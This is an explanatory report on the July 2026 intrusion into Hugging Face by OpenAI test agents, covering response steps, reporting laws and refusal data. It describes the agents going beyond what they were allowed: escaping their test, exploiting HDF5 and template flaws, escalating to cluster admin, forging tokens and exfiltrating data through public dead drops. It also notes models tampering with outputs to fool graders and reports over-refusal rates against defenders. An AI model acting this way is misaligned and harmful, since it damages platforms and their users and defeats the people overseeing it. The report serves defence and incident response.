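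OpenAI reports that its agents had already used leaked tokens in May, when agents in an unrelated experiment used six to create a repository on Hugging Face and then used one to set up a Space that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

### A dataset that pointed to the worker's own files

The first weakness let an attacker read files without running any code. HDF5 is a common scientific file format for large tables of numbers. An HDF5 file can contain its numbers or give the path of another file that holds them, a feature called external raw storage. This is useful to laboratories whose instruments write raw data to separate files. The path refers to a location on the machine that opens the HDF5 file, which in this case belonged to Hugging Face.

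On 11 July an agent published a dataset that gave the paths of files on the worker. The worker opened those files with its own permissions, treated their contents as rows of data, and returned the rows through the public preview service. One file listed the worker's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents also obtained the worker's source code, so they could study how it handled uploads.

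The agents had earlier tried a similar attack, in which the worker would fetch data from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives out temporary credentials. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses blocked those requests. The list covered only web addresses, so the worker never checked local paths against it. The permission check in Diffusers had the same kind of gap.

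A safer loader works out where every reference leads, local or remote, and refuses any that leads outside the upload's folder. For HDF5, the platform can simply reject any file that uses external storage, because a dataset on a hub should contain its own data.

OpenAI describes another HDF5 flaw, which the summary of Hugging Face's timeline does not list as an entry point. An agent used it to make a production worker read past the end of a block of memory and return a small amount of the data beyond it. Ollama's GGUF loader had a similar flaw. A rule about file paths would not prevent this kind of read, so there is good reason to assume that the next malformed file will also expose data from the worker.

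### A template in a field meant for a number

The second weakness let the agents run code. The worker used fsspec, a Python library that can present pieces of many files as one file. The dataset supplies a descriptor that lists each piece's location, starting position and length. A descriptor can contain Jinja2 templates, so its author doesn't have to write out thousands of similar entries. The worker ran these templates without a sandbox, as old versions of llama-cpp-python did with chat templates.

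Hatagale reports that the hostile template was in the field for the starting position. That field should hold only a number, but the software evaluated the text first and would have looked for a number in the result. By then, the template had run Python code with the worker's permissions.

The loader could have converted the field to a whole number and rejected the file if the conversion failed. A platform that supports templates in uploads also needs a sandbox. Turning the feature off may be better, since publishers can generate the full list on their own machines before uploading it.

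Hugging Face has closed both loading paths, which was necessary, but the two flaws do not explain how far the agents got. Exploiting them would have done little damage if the worker had held no secrets and had no useful connections.

### From the worker to the server

Hugging Face uses Kubernetes to run its workers on clusters of servers. Each server is called a node, and programs run on the nodes in units called pods. A pod should confine a program even if an attacker takes over the program.

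According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 dataset workers. The agents installed a small control program that fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded its results there. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest by the IT company noze, adds that the agents also used public text-sharing sites and over a hundred disposable addresses on a service that records web requests. All of these sites have good reputations, so a filter that blocks suspicious domains would probably have let the traffic through.

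Stricter control of outbound traffic would have slowed the agents considerably. Workers and machines that load a model for the first time should be able to reach only the services they need. Access to the hub also needs limits, because a worker that can write to any dataset can send stolen data to one that the attacker reads. The rules should also cover DNS requests, which look up the numerical address behind a name. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation from September, lists these requests among the ways the agents sent out data.

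No outbound rule would have stopped the first leak, though, because the platform's own preview service delivered the worker's secrets to the agents. The only reliable way to prevent such a leak is to keep production secrets out of the worker.

Two excessive permissions then took the agents from the pods to the nodes:

- **The metadata service.** The list of permitted addresses had kept the loader away from it, but code running in the pod could contact it directly. The agents obtained the node's temporary credentials and identified themselves to the cluster as the node.
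- **The storage driver.** This program had a service account, meaning an account for software rather than a person, that could create pods anywhere in the cluster. No rule rejected pods that asked for access to the server's own disk. noze dates the first such pod to 19:53 UTC on 11 July. It gave the agents full control of the node.

noze and Hatagale both describe a group of pods on eleven nodes that replaced themselves if someone deleted them. OpenAI is more cautious and confirms full control of at least one production node.

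A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the template attack on another worker and obtained that node's temporary credentials. The cluster let it read information about the node and its pod, but refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The other agents might have been stopped at about the same point if the storage driver's account had been as limited and the cluster had rejected pods with access to the host.

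### One credential for several clusters

Separate clusters should contain an intrusion, because an administrator of one has no rights in the others. Hugging Face had several clusters, but a single credential gave access to more than one of them.

The agents read a stored secret that, according to Hatagale, exposed 136 keys. One belonged to a tool that manages access to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the tool one credential for several clusters and had mistakenly put the tool's account in a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. Hatagale reports that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

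OpenAI states that its agents needed under 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. But its detailed findings confirm only administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and, in another, a pod with access to the host's disk. The agents also listed about 54 cluster destinations through the access tool, but listing a destination does not mean they broke into it.

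Each cluster should have its own credential for such a tool, with only the rights the tool uses there. noze argues that this misconfiguration helped the agents more than any of the previously unknown software flaws. That seems right for the spread between clusters, although the agents had to run code in a worker before they could find the credential.

The stolen secrets included a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. The agents could use it to make valid tokens, and one agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, an older collection of security tests from Berkeley. Cancelling stolen tokens does not stop someone who can make new ones, so the owner has to replace the key. It is safer to keep the key in a service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. Intruders may still be able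 to request signatures while they have access, but they cannot take the key.

### The internal network and the source code

The agents also found a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's machines as if they were on the same local network. They added a compromised node to the VPN at 21:23 UTC on 11 July, according to noze, and the container on Modal the next day.

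The two digests of Hugging Face's timeline disagree on what the number 181 counts. According to noze, the agents reached 181 devices on the network, while according to Hatagale, they joined the network 181 times. The first would show how much of the company was exposed, and the second mainly how often the agents restarted from a fresh machine, so the figure doesn't reliably measure the damage. In either case, a key that worked only once, expired quickly and admitted only listed machines would have made this step much harder.

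Because the agents had joined the VPN, they could bypass network restrictions that protected the company's code repositories. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they used a stolen key to modify a private repository and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can review. The pull request automatically started the build system, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal to an outside address. Nobody merged the change or released software that contained it, and the branch no longer exists.

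noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. Perhaps the review described the repositories after the branch had gone. OpenAI's version is more specific, so the safer conclusion is that the agents briefly changed a private repository but did not change any released software.

Requiring a person to approve each merge is a useful last check, but by then the build system has already run the proposed code. Automated builds of unapproved changes should therefore have no access to secrets or the internet. The account that proposed the change also had write access to the code, which a program that only reads code does not need.

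### Whose numbers these are

The investigators had different evidence, and their figures measure different things. Redwood Research and METR (2026), two AI safety organisations, jointly examined the agents' behaviour. Neither took payment from OpenAI, though METR notes that they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for experiments.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 actions, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Actions that investigators could recover, mostly from the agents' logs on the Modal container |
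| 41 workers | OpenAI | Dataset workers on which its agents ran code |
| Under 13 hours | OpenAI | Time from one worker to administrative and host-level access in several clusters |
| Four private repositories | OpenAI | Source code that the agents downloaded |
| Five datasets | Hugging Face | Customer content that the agents accessed |
| About 700 agents | Swarm traces | Agents that took part in the attack |
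| Roughly 1,200 agents | Redwood Research and METR | Agents in the wider investigation, which OpenAI had meant to isolate |

Hugging Face's interactive replay puts the exact number of actions at 17,613, and noze's daily figures add up to the same total. Not all of them were aimed at Hugging Face's servers. On 9 and 10 July, when 4,914 of the actions took place, the agents were still preparing and looking around. Another 7,677 took place on 11 July. Most of the actions failed, according to a Hugging Face statement reported by Fortune (2026). Hatagale counts only 56 actions, or 0.3%, that carried data out.

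The total is also a minimum, since it includes only what the investigators recovered. In the Swarm traces investigation, researchers later decoded over 80,000 pieces of attack code from chains of shortened web links. Hugging Face had not known about these links, though it said their contents duplicated material it already had.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents also read records of search queries sent to the dataset service. noze adds that the agents read the internal database behind that service but did not write to it, and that network records rule out bulk copying.

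According to OpenAI's report, one agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. OpenAI does not say how these datasets correspond to Hugging Face's list of five. The agents also got into company systems that held no datasets, and searched Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their test, according to Swarm traces.

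This habit of storing things in public exposed the stolen material to other people. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories from which the firm retrieved 510 objects, including the agents' tools and largely intact stolen files. The size of the collection is slightly uncertain, because HiddenLayer's page lists 547 objects and SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article sponsored by HiddenLayer, lists 544. The agents uploaded the objects within about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. Swarm traces found Hugging Face keys and other sensitive data behind public links more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, but it could not recall any copies strangers had made of the other data.

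Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Its evidence is strongest for published packages and container images, which it compared with their expected hashes. For the rest, the public has to rely mainly on the company's own review, and noze points out that no outside forensic investigator has publicly confirmed the finding. Organisations that recorded the hashes of their models before 9 July can check those models themselves.

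The agents' goal probably limited the damage too. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever an agent sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. According to Hatagale, the cloud's permission system blocked every real change the agents attempted there. But the agents did make changes in the Kubernetes clusters, which those permissions did not protect. An attacker with the same signing key and administrator rights who wanted to alter popular models would have been much more dangerous.

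### How the first account changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the last recovered action. It attributed the break-in to two ways of running code, including a "remote-code dataset loader". The timeline of 27 July replaced that loader with the HDF5 weakness, which exposed files without running code.

The correction matters to anyone who runs a similar service, because an operator who had read only the first version might have turned off remote code in datasets, checked that no upload could start a program, and concluded that the workers were safe. A malicious HDF5 file could still have exposed the workers' secrets to whoever uploaded it.

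In its first account, Hugging Face also referred to internal datasets and said it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. The later account identified the five datasets as customer content. Hugging Face also did not know on 16 July which model was behind the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The early disclosure was reasonable because it warned users while the investigation was still going on, but a risk assessment based on it needs updating.

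### A safer dataset worker

A worker needs the uploaded file, the software to read it, and somewhere to put the preview. Hugging Face's workers had much more than that. A platform can separate the risky part of the job from the part that needs access:

1. A trusted service downloads the dataset, using a short-lived token that works only for that dataset, and puts a copy in a temporary folder.
2. A new virtual machine opens the copy. It has no tokens, no network connection and no account in the cluster.
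3. The machine writes the preview in a simple format with a fixed maximum size.
4. The trusted service checks the format, publishes the preview and deletes the machine.

If such a machine opened the July datasets, the HDF5 file could disclose only the settings of a temporary computer, and the template could run code only where there was nothing to steal. A virtual machine is safer than an ordinary container because containers on one server share its operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the data of every customer on that server.

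Starting a virtual machine for every upload takes a lot of time and memory on a large hub. A platform could save some of both by reusing a machine for several public datasets from the same publisher. It should never process different customers' private data on the same machine, because code left behind by the first upload could read the second. Attackers can also still target the trusted service, so it has to treat the preview as hostile. The preview's format should therefore be as simple as possible.

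### Earlier break-ins at hosting platforms

In April 2024 the cloud-security firm Wiz described an experiment that showed the danger of shared workers on Hugging Face's Inference API, which runs hosted models for users. Wiz uploaded a pickle model that ran code when the service loaded it. From the pod, the researchers reached the metadata service, took on the node's identity and obtained secrets from the cluster, which might have given them access to other customers' data.

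Wiz also found that a Space could run code while Hugging Face was building it, and that this code could reach an internal store of container images shared with other customers. An attacker who replaced an image there could have changed someone else's application, even if the pods were perfectly separate.

A month later Wiz reported a similar problem at Replicate, another company that runs models for customers. A hostile model could reach a queue shared by different customers and read or alter their requests. Wiz found these flaws in controlled tests, and the companies fixed them before it published its findings. At the end of May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed a real intrusion into its Spaces platform. It suspected that someone had obtained some of the secrets that users had stored there.

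The agents in the July 2026 intrusion got in through a dataset, whereas Wiz had used a model, but they then followed much the same route, from the pod to the metadata service and then to the node's identity. Hugging Face had said in 2024 that it had resolved the issues Wiz found. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the metadata service for every pod in the affected cluster only after the 2026 intrusion.

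## Contain a breach and tell users what to do

The last recovered action of the July intrusion was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July 2026, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Nearly 58 hours had passed since the agents first read a dataset worker's secrets. Responding to such a breach involves seven steps: confirming the alert, preserving the logs, cutting access, revoking credentials, rebuilding machines, checking published files, and notifying the people affected. The steps overlap, but the order of some matters. For example, new credentials do not help while the intruder can still read them.

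### Confirm the alert

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine noise in its security records. The company credits this triage with exposing the intrusion by connecting several signals. But the agents spread through its clusters over a weekend, and nobody stopped them in time.

According to noze, several security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them during the attack. Anzenna, a security vendor, reports instead that the system connected them correctly but never paged anyone. Both say the alerts were rated too low in severity. If Anzenna is right, the triage worked and the fault was in the rule for when to page someone.

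Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In July, this could have given responders more than eleven hours to disconnect the workers, because the agents read the worker's secrets at 04:38 UTC on Saturday and did not run a command on a worker until 16:07. But a page would have helped only if the first read had raised a serious alert, and it may not have.

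Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, writes that each of the early probes was too weak to trigger an escalation. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms. Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials that no employee has a reason to use, because a single attempt to use one is enough to justify waking someone.

### Preserve the logs and cut access

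Responders should copy the logs to a system that the intruder's credentials can't reach. Disconnecting a machine from the network is usually better than switching it off, because its memory may contain evidence that disappears without power. If copying the logs would take a long time, they should disconnect the machine first.

The monitoring system needs protection too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own infrastructure on 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the records that responders rely on.

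Some of the best evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion was on another company's platform, Modal. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container there, then matched them to its own records. The timeline Schneier quotes groups the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. Other organisations in this position should ask the machine's owner to preserve the evidence, since logging in without permission may be illegal.

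Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from these logs after hosted models refused the work. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. Investigators also had to decompress and unscramble the attackers' data. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets. Investigators found the rest after they reproduced the scrambling key. A team that canceled only the credentials that the plain search found would have left three out of four exposed credentials active.

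### Revoke credentials and rebuild machines

Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and then began replacing others as a precaution. The wider replacement was justified. OpenAI says its agents obtained production database passwords, cloud keys, three types of token for the internal messaging system and dozens of keys for outside services.

Responders should first cancel keys that can create other credentials, such as the key that signed Hugging Face's identity tokens. Administrator accounts and VPN keys come next, followed by tokens that can change code or models. Responders should cancel all the credentials in each group at the same time, because an intruder who notices one fail may hurry to use the others.

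Old copies of a key can undo this work. On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage. They used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders therefore have to replace signing keys and search for material the intruder left behind.

According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean system images. The agents had scattered code from their test across the machines, and responders couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control. Lee concludes that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack from misleading evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also recommends rebuilding, but Lee helped write it, so it isn't independent support. The argument is still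 sound, because proving that a machine is clean can take longer than replacing it.

A rebuilt machine can still have the weakness that let the intruder in, or another one. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package server online on 6 July and blocked the routes its agents were known to have used. The agents reached the internet through the new server less than two days later. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes, but also closed both dataset-loading paths and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters accept.

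### Two companies, two timelines

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a security test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | | After a new alert, staff find that agents have taken over the package server, and disconnect it |
| 7 July | | Security tests resume |
| 11–12 July | Agents enter and spread through several clusters | |
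| 13 July | The security team cuts the agents' access | |
| 16 July | Publishes its first notice, with the attacker still unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | | Sees new alerts and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | Discloses its part publicly |
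| 27 July | Publishes a detailed timeline | |
| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report |

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. An internal team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, including forbidden internet access. Even after the server failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have judged the danger, did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

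The three alerts came on a Saturday and two Sundays. OpenAI did investigate them, so paging staff faster would not have solved the problem on its own. The people on call also needed a rule for when to stop a test.

OpenAI now has a rule for alerts from the system that monitors its models' written reasoning. Staff paged about a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would have helped on 19 July. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the stored secrets and took full control of a server. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before they did either.

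OpenAI also claims its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence by contacting each other. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Two were already on Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

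The companies had already been in touch three days earlier, when OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that first contact to 16 July, following a talk by OpenAI, but the later technical report gives 17 July. If the companies had exchanged technical details then, they might have found the connection before the agents attacked OpenAI's servers on 19 July. This is uncertain because OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the server's address.

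A breach notice should include indicators, meaning traces such as file hashes, account names or network addresses that other organisations can look for. Organisations that receive the notice should check their outgoing traffic as well as their own data, because the attack may have come from one of their systems. Hugging Face's first notice included an email address for reports but no indicators.

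### Check that published models are unchanged

A hub can't inspect millions of models by hand after a breach, but it can compare them with earlier records. Three kinds are useful.

The first record to check is Git's commit history. Each commit's identifier depends on the history before it, so changing an old commit also changes every later identifier. The hub can compare the current identifiers with those in a backup, list all commits made since the backup, and ask owners to confirm any made during the intrusion.

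Git handles very large files badly, so a model repository usually contains a small pointer with the weight file's SHA-256 hash, while the weights are in separate storage. If someone replaced only the stored file, the commit history would look normal. The hub therefore has to rehash the stored files and compare the results with the pointers and with a copy of the hashes kept outside the production systems.

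The hub can also compare its files with independent copies. The publisher may still have the originals, and other hubs and many users have downloaded them. A matching copy from before 9 July is strong evidence that the file is unchanged, because an intruder at the hub could not alter copies on other people's machines. Hashing everything may take a long time, so the hub should start with the small share of repositories that account for nearly all downloads.

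### What "no evidence of tampering" establishes

Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images against known hashes, but for public models, datasets and Spaces it reported only "no evidence of tampering". The strength of that claim depends on how reviewers looked for changes.

An attacker with production credentials may be able to make changes that look legitimate, or interfere with the logs. So readers would need to know how many models Hugging Face rehashed, where it kept the original hashes, and which logs the agents could not have altered, but neither the first notice nor noze's summary of the later timeline includes this.

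A review may also miss a change that the attacker has reversed. Hugging Face's review apparently missed the change when the agents briefly modified the private code repository. If an attacker replaced a public model for an hour and then restored it, the hub's current files would be clean, but anyone who downloaded the model during that hour would still have the bad version.

Given their goal, the agents are unlikely to have tampered with public models in July, but users could not assume the same of a criminal who gained the same access.

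### What users should do

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It gave no exact dates for the intrusion, so users had to guess how far back to look. The detailed timeline gave the dates eleven days later. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had disclosed much less by then.

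After a breach at a hub, users should take these steps:

1. Cancel every token for the hub and create new ones with only the rights each program needs. Replace any passwords or keys stored on the platform too, such as the secrets of a Space.
2. Review commits, new repositories, new Spaces and changes to organisation members. For the July case, the review should start on 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first used exposed tokens to write to the platform.
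3. Compare the hashes of downloaded models with those recorded at approval. If there is no earlier record, compare the files with the publisher's originals or with a copy that someone downloaded before the breach.
4. Search logs, model caches and internal storage for known indicators. Finding nothing is weak evidence in a case like July's, because the agents sent much of their traffic through ordinary public services.
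5. Treat any machine that ran a malicious repository as compromised, even if a virus scan finds nothing.

Most users needed only the first three steps in July, because nothing suggests that the intrusion put malicious code on their machines. The fifth step applies to cases such as the fake Privacy Filter, where victims ran the attacker's script themselves. Downloading a repository without opening or running anything in it is much less serious.

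Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends searching developers' computers, automated build machines and model-testing systems for that repository, and isolating any machine that ran its code. Responders should save any evidence they need before wiping the machine. The owner should end all active sessions and replace the exposed credentials from a clean device. infosecge warns against relying on cleaning tools instead of reinstalling the system.

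### Reporting duties in the European Union

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for personal data to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that handles data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 normally requires the responsible organisation to tell those affected.

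The agents read search-query records at Hugging Face, so the company's duties under GDPR depend on whether those records could identify people and put them at risk. Hugging Face says it reported the incident to law enforcement. Its notice doesn't mention reporting to a data protection authority, but companies don't always make such reports public.

The NIS2 Directive covers important services, including many cloud providers. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For cloud providers, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 treats an incident as significant if it could lead to the theft of trade secrets. A hub that runs customers' models may well count as a cloud provider, and stolen private source code could be a trade secret. EU countries apply NIS2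 through their own laws, so the operator also has to check the rules in the country where it has its main establishment.

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies that make software and connected devices to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty began on 11 September 2026, so it didn't apply when the agents exploited the flaws in JFrog's package server in July.

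Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The July intrusion does not clearly meet that definition.

### Reporting duties in the United States

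The United States has no single disclosure deadline for all companies. Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K gives companies listed on US stock markets four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI was listed in July. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia will have to decide whether any later breach at the hub is material.

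Every U.S. state has its own law on breaches of personal information. Since January 2026, California's law (Civil Code section 1798.82) has generally required companies to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. It covers listed kinds of information, including an email address together with the password to an online account. A stolen program token may not be among them, even if it gives access to valuable models, so users can't rely on the law to ensure they are told of the theft.

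California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their outputs to fool automated graders, but saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this behavior meets the definition.

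The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act gives the operators it covers 72 hours to report an incident. This requirement depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so operators need to check whether that rule is in force and covers them.

Authorities can also demand information when no reporting deadline applies. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. A company that receives such a demand has to stop routinely deleting relevant logs and messages, and to preserve those on machines it is about to rebuild.

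## Analyse the attack when hosted models refuse the evidence

After cutting off the July intrusion, Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. The logs were full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the agents' control program. The investigators first sent them to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), and ran it on its own machines.

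Hugging Face did not name the providers, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also calls the models "unnamed". Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, says they came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Finnish news site ETN reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later told an audience in Helsinki that the company had tried several models before it turned to an open one. The number of refusals and the share of requests that got through are not public.

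### What the open model did

Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the whole log. The agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity.

According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the investigators also used open-weight models, "in particular" GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the agents' scrambled code. Other open models may therefore have helped, and some of the code presumably remains unread.

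Hugging Face claims that this approach took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible for a first reading of the log, but the company gives no comparison, and the detailed timeline came out eleven days after the first notice. It has also published no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model misread an event. This log was easy to misread because it contained the agents' monologues and the test code that looked like rootkits, as SANS notes.

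Hugging Face says that GLM-5.2 analysed the attack, and that a separate triage system, whose model the company does not name, had helped to detect it. Some reports gave GLM-5.2 too much credit, as in the headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

### Why a guardrail blocks the evidence

An investigator might paste an attacker's script into a model and ask what the script does. An attacker could send the same request, perhaps to adapt the script for another target, and a good explanation would help both of them.

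In its help pages, OpenAI distinguishes two ways a provider can block such a request. Software around the model can stop, slow or reroute the request before the model completes it, or the model itself can refuse. Hugging Face's description sounds more like the first, but isn't conclusive.

AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. Such rerouting is easy to miss, so an investigator who doesn't record which model answered may trust a weaker model's analysis of the evidence.

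Asking users who they are does not solve the problem, because attackers lie. According to AsiaOne, attackers in several recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. Anyone can write "I am responding to an incident", so a provider has little reason to rely on it.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or stated purpose. The framework has five measures: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to explain a script that an attacker has already used would probably do well on these measures, but a request to repair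 the script so that it works against a new target would not.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often models refuse defenders. It uses 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate.

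| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user had permission | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

The last two rows are the reverse of what one would expect, since a user who mentions permission ought to be less suspicious. The statements themselves seem to cause some of the refusals. When the researchers removed them from the refused requests, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. People may also mention permission mainly when they ask for something sensitive, which could explain part of the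 difference.

They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission. The published percentages imply only about ten such conversations, so this figure deserves little weight.

Single words only partly explain which requests the models refuse. The researchers trained simple programs to predict refusals. A program that used only attack words and claims of permission scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models apparently refuse requests that generally resemble harmful ones, so an investigator can't expect to avoid refusals just by deleting the word "exploit".

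The refusal rates are only a rough guide, because the researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as well as outright refusals, and identified both by searching for typical phrases. The three models they tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024. Providers have since changed both their models and their filters, so the rates are not an estimate for the models that Hugging Face tried in 2026.

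The zero for log analysis probably differs from Hugging Face's experience because log analysis covers very different material. Campbell and colleagues note that the students' log questions shared little vocabulary with attacks, and Hugging Face's log contained the attacks themselves.

There is less evidence about newer models. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates, but gives no figure. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block in April after Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in Git. This case shows that a request can be blocked even when it looks harmless, but it can't show how often that happens.

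OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's filters "can also block legitimate defensive work". It also reports an internal test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of advanced security requests. Those requests were for things such as exploit chains and login bypasses, so the result does not show how often the model refuses to help people read logs.

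### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

In a trusted-access programme, the provider checks a customer in advance and relaxes some guardrails for that customer's account. OpenAI's programme is Daybreak and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table gives their terms at the end of November and the start of December 2026, taken from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

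| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for incident response and malware analysis | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Who can apply | Organisations, governments, and adults with an eligible paid plan | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan |
| Main checks | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Identity or business registration, multi-factor login, and API keys replaced at least every seven days |
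| Target for a decision | None published | Two days |
| Tiers for offensive testing | Daybreak Red, for organisations | Red Team Access (two weeks, currently longer) and Specialized Access (no target), both for organisations |
| What stays off limits | Work without permission or with malicious intent | The same, and in every tier mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference |
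| Storage of requests | No exemption from storage by default | Storage required, with some exemptions |

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

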